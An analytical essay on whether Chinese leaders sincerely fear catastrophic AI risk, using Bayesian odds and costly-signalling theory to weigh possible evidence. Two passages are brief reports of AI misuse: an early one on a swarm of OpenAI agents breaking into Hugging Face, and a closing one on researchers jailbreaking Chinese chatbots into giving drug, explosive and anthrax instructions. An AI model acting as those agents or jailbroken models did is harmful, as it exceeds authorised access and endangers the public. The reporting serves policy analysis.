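# What Would Change Minds About Whether China's Leaders Fear Catastrophic AI Risk

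## The two camps and what they disagree about

The United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) trail American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by six to seven months. Many researchers in both countries believe that AI carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass harm, including from loss of human control over AI or its use to make weapons of mass destruction. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's software agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In September the two governments agreed to keep talking about AI safety, and Washington proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according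 to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

Anyone in Washington who proposes slowing AI development soon hears that China won't slow down. Chinese officials say they take the danger seriously, but people who fear AI disagree about whether to believe them. If the officials' concern is hollow, export controls (the American rules that keep the best AI chips out of China) look like the main safeguard, and an American slowdown that lasted longer than the American lead would give the lead to a government that has no plan to slow down. If the concern is real enough to change what Beijing does, a treaty is worth trying to negotiate, and the US might not have to slow down alone.

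### Hawks and cooperation advocates

The China hawks in this dispute worry about AI risk, doubt that Beijing's stated concern is sincere, and want the United States to keep its lead rather than rely on Chinese restraint. Cooperation advocates worry about the same risk but think Chinese concern is, or can become, real enough to support agreements with Beijing.

Both definitions leave out a louder group. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how investors such as Marc Andreessen have used the Chinese threat to argue against AI safety rules altogether. People who think the danger is overblown have little reason to care whether Xi Jinping fears it.

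The most prominent hawk is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls for slower AI development and for coordination with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible". He expects Chinese projects to continue even if America slows down, and warns that if it slows by more than its lead, "CCP-associated projects will pull ahead" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). Qian opens *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* with that warning, and reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer from any of them.

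Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a starker argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. According to Transformer, he predicted that the Party would come to recognize the importance of artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do), and argued that the survival of the free world was at stake. Anthropic says that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead" in developing and deploying AI.

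On the other side, Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, wrote an article for *Time* titled "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S." The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the supposed race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could come true because people act on it. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, more tentatively sees signs of an opening for talks on losing control of AI. It argues that refusing to test the opening would be more foolish than trying and failing.

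Nearly everyone quoted in this argument has a stake in it. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies. Concordia advises Chinese government bodies and sits on committees that write national standards. One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors wrote the Transformer article. Having a stake doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to judge their claims mainly by what they cite.

Many people don't fit neatly into either camp. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". The China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, quoted the line in July 2025 as an example of wishful thinking. A month earlier, Clark (2025) had told Congress to maintain and strengthen the chip controls, and said of dangerous behaviour in AI models that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". The two statements are compatible, since a government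 can fear a risk and still manage it badly. Amodei has also become harder to place. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and applauded the White House for setting up an incident hotline with Beijing.

### Four claims that people run together

Much of the quarrel over whether China "takes AI risk seriously" comes from packing four claims into one phrase:

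- (a) China's leaders believe that AI could cause a catastrophe.
- (b) They would accept economic or strategic costs to prevent one.
- (c) They would keep an agreement when nobody could observe them breaking it.
- (d) They are racing towards human-level or stronger AI.

Claim (a) is about belief, which is harder to assess than it looks because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A call for AI *anquan* may refer to losing control of an AI system, to hacking, or to a chatbot that departs from the official line on Taiwan. Alex Colville of the China Media Project argues that Beijing's version of AI safety puts the political security of the regime first. Hawks can use his argument, though he is not quite one of them, since he urges caution about shared vocabulary and does not argue for an American lead. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, likewise finds that Chinese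 policymakers are for now more worried about social instability and deepfakes of leaders than about extinction.

It also matters whose AI China's leaders fear. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*. His fear sounds sincere, but it is at least as good a reason to speed up China's AI development as to slow it down.

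Someone can accept claim (a) in full and still deny (b), the willingness to make sacrifices. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report, concludes that Beijing recognises the threat and means to catch up first. China's internet regulator has warned in writing that AI might one day compete with humanity for control, and Xi has said that AI must stay under human control. Yet the government defends its pace of development, and its foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering".

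Analysts give different reasons why belief in the risk has not led to matching sacrifices. Chan argues that Chinese companies, short of computing power, think the danger is a long way off, that policymakers seem to agree, and that people don't make sacrifices now for a remote problem. If he is right, China should become more willing to make them as its systems improve. Kendra Schaefer, a technology policy analyst, argues in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes the risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem, so better Chinese models would not change its position. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, wrote that China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States, and that their advisers liked to cite an old Party saying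 that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

These motives are not unique to China. Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that if the two countries were neck and neck, it would make rational sense for both to keep pushing, "absent very strong evidence of danger". In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania raises a harder question for cooperation advocates, which is why a state that so readily uses force against potential harms has not already tried to slow AI research. Beijing has the means to do so, so either its leaders do not believe in the catastrophe, or they think it is distant, or they fear something else more. The lack of a slowdown is consistent with all three explanations.

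Claim (c) concerns trust, and a government could satisfy (a) and (b) but not (c). A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, models the problem as a race between two players. The model has four quantities: the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. In one region of the model, both players would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. The column places Amodei's essay in the second region and adds that, in the model, the laggard stops sprinting when its perceived cost of catastrophe rises, not when its supply of chips falls. If that is right, claim (a) would matter more than export controls. But the model takes the laggard's perceived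 cost as an input, and the two camps disagree about how high Beijing perceives that cost to be.

People say less about (c) than about the other claims. Amodei writes of "the challenges of verifying compliance", which is a worry about what outsiders could see, not a prediction that Beijing would cheat. How much (c) matters depends on the agreement. The column points out that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one answering everyday questions. By contrast, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the proposed notification system needs no strategic trust beforehand, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable.

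### Why a race would not settle the question of fear

Claim (d) gets the most attention in Washington. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents it as a debate between a Believer, who points to a decade of high-level commitment and state funding, and a Skeptic, who doubts that Beijing has the focus or the urgency. The evidence has shifted since then. China's new Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions exploring paths to general AI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a movement that started with scientists and is gaining influence in Beijing, rather than a top-down Manhattan Project.

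The camps disagree partly about which goal China is racing toward, since a country could be racing to build human-level AI but not AI far beyond it. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese labs tend to define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously as a goal, but not yet AI far beyond that level.

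Even if (d) is true, it doesn't follow that China's leaders are unafraid, because people can race to build AI while fearing it. Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. His company, Anthropic, still keeps building more capable models because he believes it can do so safely and doesn't want authoritarian states to get there first.

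China has its own examples. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, told employees in July that the company would spend two years on AI systems that improve themselves. He also said it would invest in what he called "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars to understand how AI makes decisions. In a blog post translated in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu dreads a future where a few companies hold the best AI and everyone else makes do with the rest, but he sees "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He fears lost work and concentrated power rather than machines out of control, but his reasoning is the same, that the others would continue even if he stopped.

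The inference also fails in the other direction, because China could choose not to race for reasons other than caution. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia says that Beijing's preference for spreading AI through the economy suits a country with strong industry and plenty of sector-specific data, and a country with fewer advanced chips has less reason to bet everything on AGI. A country that is behind may also have less to fear. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered aloud whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that Americans debate, and suggested that Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" to feel them, which implies that more racing would produce more fear. Thorbecke cites his remark in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* as a sign of how badly the debate has gone.

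### Who speaks for "China"

All four claims are about the top leadership, meaning Xi Jinping, who heads both the Party and the state, and the senior officials around him in the Politburo. Outsiders hear from this group least. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called Xi's July 2026 address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai a rare speech on the subject. She wrote in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that his fullest earlier remarks came from Politburo study sessions, of which the public saw only summaries. Party publications provide some further evidence, but readers disagree about how much weight to give them. When the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned in November that AI could threaten human survival, some readers took the article as the journal's own view and not a shift in policy.

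Ministries and regulators say much more, but their messages differ. On Monday 14 September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published an update to its safety framework that noted AI's growing capacity for deception. The same day, a foreign ministry spokesman made the "fearmongering" remark. Hawks can accurately quote the spokesman, and advocates of cooperation can accurately quote the regulator. Most likely, each was doing its job, with the regulator addressing developers and the spokesman answering an American proposal that he saw as an attempt to hobble a rival. Sheehan adds that several parts of the Chinese state have been competing to lead AI governance, so an agency may publish a text partly to gain authority.

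Other evidence comes from advisers and scientists. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, has signed warnings about human extinction. Wen Gao, who co-wrote a 2021 paper on catastrophic risk from AGI, has led a Politburo study session on AI. Sheehan argues that such people have more influence in Beijing than their counterparts have in Washington, because academics fill the government's advisory bodies. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, stresses that experts may advise only within boundaries set by the state and are not an independent source of pressure. When the law professor Lao Dongyan criticised state surveillance, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. A public warning from Yao is therefore good evidence that the argument can circulate near the top and that the leadership tolerates it, but much weaker evidence that the leadership agrees.

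Companies are the worst guide to what the leadership believes. Wang says their founders leave the large questions, including what AI is for and what limits to place on it, to the state. Yet most of the vivid evidence on claim (d), including Tang's speech to his staff, comes from companies, while most of the evidence on claim (a) comes from regulators and scientists. A company's plan to build self-improving AI is evidence of the leadership's views only if the state ordered, funded or knowingly allowed it. The line between company and state is also getting harder to draw, as DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese lab, is now partly state-owned.

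## How an observation can tell a sincere concern from a professed one

Almost any government gains something by saying that it worries about AI catastrophe, so such statements alone are weak evidence for claim (b), that China's leaders would accept economic or strategic losses to prevent one. To see what would be stronger evidence, suppose that China's government is either sincere, and would accept those losses, or cynical, and would make the same statements without being willing to accept them. Real governments fall between these two types, but two are enough to show how the reasoning works.

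In *Absence of Evidence*, the statistics writer Downey calls an observation evidence for a hypothesis if it would be more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternative. So even when a sincere government would clearly give a certain speech, one also has to ask how often a cynical government would give it. People on both sides of this dispute tend to skip that step.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

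The likelihood ratio puts a number on the comparison. It is the probability of the observation if claim (b) is true, divided by its probability if claim (b) is false. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, then says how far a belief should move:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A hawk who gives claim (b) a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. A cooperation advocate who gives it 60% has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5.

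Now suppose that Xi gives a speech about keeping AI under human control, and that a sincere government would be 1.2 times as likely as an insincere one to produce it. The hawk's odds that the concern is sincere rise to 0.13 (a probability of about 12%) and the advocate's to 1.8 (about 64%). Suppose instead that Beijing orders a leading Chinese lab to stop training its best model, at a real sacrifice, and that a sincere government would be ten times as likely to do so. Then the hawk's odds rise to 1.1 (just over 50%) and the advocate's to 15 (about 94%). All the numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

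| | Hawk | Cooperation advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting belief in claim (b) | 10% | 60% |
| After the speech (ratio 1.2) | about 12% | about 64% |
| After the halt (ratio 10) | about 53% | about 94% |

The speech leaves the dispute where it was. After the halt, both people think claim (b) more likely than not, though the hawk only barely. In one sense they disagree as much as before, since the advocate's odds are 13.5 times the hawk's at every stage. Evidence that two people weigh equally can lead them to the same decision even though their initial difference remains.

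Many speeches don't add up to the evidence that one halt provides, because Chinese officials repeat a line once the leadership has set it. Thirteen speeches with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would have a combined ratio of about 10.7 if each were independent evidence, but the thirteenth speech adds almost nothing when a ministry would echo Xi's words whether or not the government's concern was sincere.

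### When the camps weigh the same event differently

So far the hawk and the advocate have disagreed only about their starting probabilities. They may also assign different likelihood ratios to the same event, and that disagreement is harder to resolve.

Suppose the hawk thinks a sincere government would order the halt with a probability of 50% and a cynical one with a probability of 40%. His ratio is then 1.25, and the halt moves him from 10% to about 12%, no further than a speech would. The advocate, who still uses a ratio of 10, moves from 60% to 94%. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but the same event has widened the gap between them from 50 points to 82.

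People who favour racing seem to assume payoffs that would give even a cynical government a reason to order a damaging halt. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives a country 4 if it races while its rival holds back, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute this picture, and they warn that only the order of the numbers matters. But anyone who accepts it has to expect a good deal of false restraint. A government that is racing anyway gains if it can persuade its rival to stop, so it has a motive to profess caution and even to accept some loss to appear sincere.

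The hawk can therefore defend his low ratio, and other people can examine it. He has to explain what a cynical Beijing would hope to gain from the halt, how likely it was to succeed, and why a gesture that gave up less wouldn't have worked. The advocate has to explain why a cynical Beijing would so rarely call a halt. These questions are narrower than whether China is sincere, and evidence can help answer them.

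### Why a test has to cut both ways

In an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a rule he calls conservation of expected evidence. Under this rule, a person's confidence in a claim before looking at the evidence must equal the average of the confidence levels they might have afterward, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If every possible outcome would raise their confidence, they should have been more confident already, or they are reasoning badly. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the story of Friedrich Spee, a seventeenth-century priest who heard the confessions of many women accused of witchcraft. The court took an accused woman's flight as proof of guilt, but if she stayed, it concluded that the devil had held her there and still counted this against her.

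China watchers can interpret the evidence so that neither official silence about catastrophic risk nor an official warning could change their minds. A hawk may read the silence as indifference and the warning as a tactic, while an advocate may read the silence as quiet diligence and the warning as sincere.

The rule also determines how far beliefs should move. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a low probability of strong evidence in one direction must balance a high probability of weak evidence in the other. For the halt, a ratio of 10 could mean that a sincere government has a 20% chance of ordering one in a given year and a cynical government a 2% chance. If the year passes without a halt, the hawk's probability for claim (b) should drop from 10% to about 8%, and the advocate's from 60% to about 55%. The drops are small because even a sincere government usually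 wouldn't have ordered a halt that year. After three years without one, if the chances stay the same and each year counts as separate evidence, the advocate should be at about 45% and no longer think the claim more likely than not.

An advocate can resist this, sometimes with good reason. Inaction is evidence only when a sincere government would have been more likely to act than an insincere one. Chan's account suggests that Chinese companies believe Chinese systems are not yet dangerous enough to justify a halt. If that is right, a sincere government would not order one either, and Beijing's inaction shows nothing. But an advocate who makes this argument should say what level of capability, or what kind of accident, would lead a sincere government to act. Otherwise the test can be postponed indefinitely. The same discipline applies to a hawk who says that a halt would change his mind. If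 he means it, each year in which Beijing had cause to order a halt and did not should make him slightly more hawkish, and he is entitled to say so.

### Costly signals

The standard explanation for why a halt should count for more than a speech comes from the study of crises between states. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a claim credible. They can sink costs, which means spending resources up front, as when they mobilise troops. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they fail to follow through, usually by staking their reputation before a domestic audience. Political scientists call that later punishment an audience cost.

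A sunk cost doesn't change what a government will want to do afterwards, since the money is gone either way. It is informative only because a sincere government would pay it and a cynical one would not. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that convincing Washington is worth 5 to a cynical Beijing and 12 to a sincere one, which also values the lower risk of disaster. Both would pay 3, so an act that costs 3 doesn't distinguish them. Only the sincere government would pay 8. Neither would pay 15, so a hawk who demands a sacrifice that large is not testing sincerity, because a sincere government would refuse too.

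In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning that they never incur the costs and then fail to act when challenged. Fearon noted that this logic seems not to operate in all real cases and left this as a puzzle. Part of the trouble is that real signals have more than one effect. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising troops costs money whatever happens and also raises the chance of winning a war. In a model with both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. The same could hold for AI. A Chinese programme to test dangerous models costs money, but it also teaches Chinese engineers how the most capable models work, which a government in an AI race would want to know anyway.

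Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) expanded Fearon's two types of costly signal to four, based on whether the government bears the cost now or later and whether the amount depends on its keeping its word. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the four types to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

| Type of cost | When the government pays | Examples for AI in the CSET report |
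|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Licensing and registration rules for algorithms; large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Sustained verification of AI systems; tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Policy statements; votes in multilateral bodies; public commitments to test models |
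| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover some of the cost by keeping its word | Investments in AI models that people can interpret; commitments to help develop standards |

The list is useful, but several items on it would barely help distinguish a Chinese government that fears catastrophe from one that only claims to. For example, China already keeps a registry of algorithms. Registration takes companies time and money, but it also helps the state control what citizens see, so a government with no fear of catastrophe would want it too. An expensive act can therefore be almost equally likely from either government, which gives it a likelihood ratio close to 1.

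The entries under tied hands depend on somebody punishing a broken promise. Quek cites research suggesting that audience costs exist in authoritarian states as well as democracies. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature and finds weaker evidence that these costs are typically big enough to bind a leader. In China the Party also controls most of the press that would have to report the broken promise. Xi would be embarrassed if he pledged to restrain Chinese labs and then dropped the pledge, but it's hard to say how much, and a hawk can reasonably assume the embarrassment wouldn't be enough to hold him to it.

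The size of the cost seems to matter to ordinary observers too. Quek told 1,707 American adults about a country that threatens war over territory, and varied the type of cost behind the threat and the size of that cost, from 0 to 10. For sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands, a cost of 2 made the threat no more believable than a cost of 0, while a cost of 10 made it much more believable. Only reducible costs helped even when they were low. These were members of the public judging a threat between imaginary countries, so the result is little direct evidence of how officials in Washington would judge a Chinese promise of restraint. If it carries over, several small Chinese gestures would be a poor substitute for one large one.

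### Whether the theory survives very large stakes

Fearon wrote about threats, whereas the question about China concerns reassurance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. Patell and Guest are pessimistic about sunk costs. In the window described above, the sincere government valued being believed more than the cynical one did. They argue that the reverse is true when a decisive advantage is at stake. An aggressive state that avoids a preventive war gets the chance to dominate everyone afterwards, so it gains more from looking harmless than a restrained state does. It will therefore accept any sunk cost that the restrained state would accept, and wait for that chance.

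Applied to Beijing, this argument is probably the best theoretical support a hawk has for a ratio near 1, but it depends on the strong assumptions that the state is on course for a decisive advantage and knows it. Patell and Guest say that restraint becomes easier to demonstrate when rivals doubt that such an advantage is possible or that the country will be the one to gain it. Chinese labs trail American ones, so a cynical Beijing that feigned caution today could mostly gain a better chance of catching up, which is valuable but not worth every sacrifice. The hawk's argument would be stronger if China drew level.

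Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that fall only on a government that breaks its word. In escrow, for example, a state hands over assets that it recovers if it honours the commitment and forfeits if it does not. They concede that the assets might still look trivial beside the gains from cheating. They add that no signal completely solves the problem of changing intentions. Leaders are replaced, and those who stay may want different things once they have more power. A halt in 2026 would therefore be better evidence about the leaders who ordered it than about what they or their successors would do in 2030.

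### What talk can still carry

History suggests that a statement can be informative even when the speaker risks nothing by making it, so the speech in the worked example need not have a ratio of exactly 1. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, describes how Bismarck's Germany told Russia, privately and as delicately as it could, that it could not promise to stay neutral if a conflict threatened to weaken Austria permanently. No public heard the message and Germany faced no explicit penalty for sending it, so most theories imply that the Russians should have learned nothing from it. Bismarck nonetheless thought the message had created a "new situation" between the two countries, because Russia now had more reason to expect Germany to fight for Austria.

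Germany plausibly had little to gain by offending Russia with a false message. If so, words count for more when they are unwelcome to the people who hear them. A Chinese official who tells Chinese companies that they must slow down would then give stronger evidence of concern than one who tells foreigners what they would like to hear, that China cares about safety.

The audience matters for written evidence as well. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents, leaving out international declarations to see what each country tells its own people. It found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk it tracked except privacy. Because these texts were not written to win over the US government, they are better evidence than a summit communiqué. But the strong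 overlap concerned matters such as transparency and reliability, which a government could care about without fearing catastrophe, so the ratio for claim (b) is still not far above 1.

A signal normally has to require enough sacrifice to discourage imitators. Sawada and colleagues argue that if a state binds itself in advance to a rule that fixes which signal it will send in which circumstances, the signals only need to be distinguishable. They give the American system of military alert levels as a partial example, since it ties levels of threat to set actions that rivals can observe. An equivalent for AI might be a Chinese law requiring any lab whose model passes a stated danger threshold to stop training and report it abroad. Each report could then be informative even if it required little sacrifice. This depends on whether the rule really binds, and a hawk will ask who in China could hold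 the Party to it.

### Three questions for any candidate observation

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) offers a philosophical framework for interpreting companies' good behaviour. It covers how hard a signal is to fake, how context changes its meaning and how that meaning shifts over time. For China, these factors and the likelihood ratio reduce to three practical questions.

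To show sincere concern, an action has to make Beijing give up more than a cynical government could hope to gain by seeming sincere. The loss has to fall on the state, not only on a company, and it should be a loss of something a hawk thinks Beijing values. If he believes Beijing's goal is to catch up with the United States, money spent on conferences and institutes will not impress him, but months of lost training time might.

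Every motive for an act other than fear of catastrophe makes a cynical government more likely to perform it, which moves the ratio closer to 1. Beijing might halt a lab's training because the lab had too few chips to finish, because its founder had fallen out of favour, or because the model produced statements about the Party that censors could not remove. In the worked example, the 2% chance assigned to a cynical government has to cover all of these possibilities. If together they make a halt more likely than that, the ratio of 10 is too high.

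**Can outsiders verify it?** Suppose a sincere government still has a 20% chance of halting a lab in a given year. A cynical one has a 2% chance of halting it and an 8% chance of announcing a halt while secretly continuing the work. Outsiders who see only the announcement then have a 20% chance of seeing one from a sincere government and a 10% chance from a cynical one. The ratio falls from 10 to 2, and the hawk's probability that the government is sincere ends at about 18% instead of 53%. Inspectors who could rule out a fake halt would restore the original ratio, so a halt that outsiders can check may be more informative than a larger sacrifice they can't. Patell and Guest note that checking is hard because outsiders would need to know what the declared AI systems can do and that no undeclared ones exist, which could mean tracking large amounts of compute across a whole country.

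The easier an act is for foreigners to see, the more likely it is that Beijing performed it for them to see. CSET observes that not all signals are intentional. The unintended ones are especially useful here. If Beijing secretly ordered a stop to training and the order leaked, it can hardly have been meant to lull Washington. The leaked order would be better evidence of sincerity than the same order announced at a press conference, provided that someone could confirm the leak was real.

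## What each side has said would change its view

Likelihood ratios help settle an argument only if people commit to them beforehand, by naming the observations that would change their views and roughly how much. Most people in the debate about China have made looser commitments. A few state an update condition, an observation that they say in advance would change their beliefs. More often, analysts offer an indicator, a development to watch, without saying how much it would change their views. Hawks tend to state preconditions, things they want in place before the United States signs a deal.

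Conditions for signing a treaty are easy to mistake for evidence that would change someone's view. An American official could get inspectors into Chinese data centres, sign a treaty, and still believe that Beijing would cheat as soon as the inspectors left.

Even when a side names evidence that would change its view, the description can be too vague to test. It needs a threshold, so that both sides can agree on whether the event has happened, and a deadline, so that the event's absence eventually counts as evidence too.

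### Signs that China is racing

In early 2025, ChinaTalk published a staged debate over claim (d), that China is racing towards human-level AI. The Skeptic won, but the anonymous author cautioned that if the government or major investors began "radically centralizing resources" and also changed their tone in public, this "could signal change".

The author doesn't say how much centralisation would be radical, but figures in the debate could help a reader set a threshold. The Skeptic dismisses an industry ministry programme that aimed at data centres of 1,024 chips, and points out that nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000, as American companies were. The Skeptic says China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of that size, but spread them across small sites. Investors who expected AGI soon would be pooling them. One state-backed cluster of 100,000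 advanced chips might therefore be a fair threshold, if the author would accept it.

The change of tone is harder to identify, because the Skeptic had already dismissed one. In spring 2023 the Politburo called for developing what can be translated as either AGI or general-purpose AI. The Skeptic prefers the second reading, citing a *People's Daily* article from a couple of months later that described systems able to do several tasks, not systems that outthink people. That reading may well be right, but anyone could use the same argument to discount the mention of general AI in the 2026 Five-Year Plan.

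The Believer can also explain away contrary evidence. When Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang says that China won't join in "unrestrained international competition", the Believer calls it diplomatic rhetoric. When the Skeptic mentions the missing clusters, the Believer replies that China would build them if it had the chips. That reply is at least testable, because the Believer would have to reconsider if Chinese companies got plenty of advanced chips and still scattered them.

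Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke were firmer in The Wire China in 2025. They wrote that China "is not presently racing towards AGI" and didn't say what would prove them wrong, but their reasons could serve as tests. Most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, the top leaders had yet to make it a national priority, and there were no signs of major investment in anything like the Manhattan Project. Any of these could change, and the second arguably began to change with the Five-Year Plan. "Presently" is a fair qualifier, but it means that a Chinese race starting in 2027 would not show that they were mistaken in 2025.

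Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that if China's leaders believed in superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), they wouldn't be "so blasé" about America having AI one or two years ahead of theirs, since their strength in drones and humanoid robots would then matter much less. This implies that alarm in Beijing about America's lead could change his view. Some alarm has appeared since. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a top Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantages to hinder innovation elsewhere. But a government can resent a rival's lead for ordinary commercial reasons, and Alexander's remark doesn't indicate how much alarm would be enough.

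In *Careless talk on US-China AI competition*, a 2023 forum post signed "Oly", the author objects to sentences in which "China" smuggles, buys and builds chips, as if a single mind directed every company and ministry. Oly lists the questions on which this objection depends, above all how quickly and completely a government could seize the AI talent and computing power within its borders. An answer would presumably change Oly's view, since Oly describes most of the post's remarks as "somewhat weakly held". Oly doesn't name an event that would settle the question, but an obvious candidate would be a Chinese ministry taking over a private lab and redirecting its staff within weeks.

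### Signs that the concern is real

The most useful indicators for claims (a) and (b), about belief and willingness to sacrifice, concern the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese universities and institutes that represents China abroad on AI safety. It launched in February 2025 with government backing. In 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* said that a "key indicator" is whether Chinese developers comply with their safety commitments. It added that a larger role for CnAISDA inside China would be "even stronger evidence" that the leadership was focused on the risks of the most advanced AI.

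The second statement comes close to being an update condition, because it gives a direction and ranks one observation above another. But it doesn't describe the domestic role. In 2025 CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, so almost anything would be an increase. An office that publishes guidance would be much weaker evidence than one that tests every leading model before release and can block it. What the office tested for would also matter, since a government with no fear of catastrophe could also want a body that checks chatbots for political mistakes.

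Chinese companies' compliance was already poor when AI Frontiers published this indicator. Seventeen Chinese companies had signed safety commitments in December 2024, but DeepSeek was missing when the companies renewed them in July 2025. None of the Chinese companies that had signed an earlier set of commitments at a summit in Seoul had fulfilled them. But compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide. If companies also break them in countries that plainly do worry about AI, then Chinese companies' failure to comply is only weak evidence of indifference.

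Other specialists name things to watch. In DigiChina's forum on Xi's July 2026 speech, Rebecca Arcesati wrote that it would be key to see whether such signals led to faster technical safety research "or a tighter regulatory grip on the industry". She doesn't say whether a tighter grip would be a sign of fear or of the usual appetite for control. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, saw "a subtle but meaningful posture shift" and said it remained to be seen whether words would become action. Without a definition of action, the two sides could disagree about whether it had happened, because a cooperation advocate could count the next set of standards while a hawk waited for a halted training run.

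In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer writes that she "won't be convinced" that the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China is setting up in Shanghai, is gaining traction until she sees a broader range of countries sign on. That condition has little to do with whether Xi fears catastrophe. She also predicts that the speech will most likely lead, "in the immediate future", to more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can release. This prediction can be checked against events, but she doesn't say that she would treat the result as evidence of motive.

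### Two readings of the same pledge

The December 2024 commitments settled little because nobody had agreed beforehand on what they would mean. Carnegie Endowment (2024) had already described a significant shift in how China's AI world "views and discusses" safety. When the companies signed, Scott Singer of Carnegie saw "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and Western developers on safeguards. Alex Colville of the China Media Project replied in July 2025 that 10 of the 17 signatories had contributed to a national standard that puts violations of "core socialist values" at the top of its list of safety risks. Under the standard, developers are to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. Colville thinks this is what the companies meant by testing for safety.

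Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, doesn't say in his July article what would change his mind. He comes closer in a later one, written towards the end of 2025, where he argues that outsiders should measure Beijing's promises against "observable safety failures". He and his colleagues got DeepSeek and Alibaba chatbots to give instructions for making drugs, explosives and anthrax, using a trick that OpenAI had long since blocked. This took about five minutes, while British government testers had reported that some models took up to seven hours to crack.

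Resistance to such tricks is useful to measure because anyone can repeat the test and the result is a number, but it is a weaker measure of what China's leaders believe. Colville himself argues that companies and provincial governments often override Beijing's safety priorities when growth is at stake, as they did for decades with environmental rules. If so, chatbots could remain easy to trick even if the leadership were sincerely afraid. An improvement would be ambiguous too, because companies have commercial reasons to fix an embarrassing flaw.

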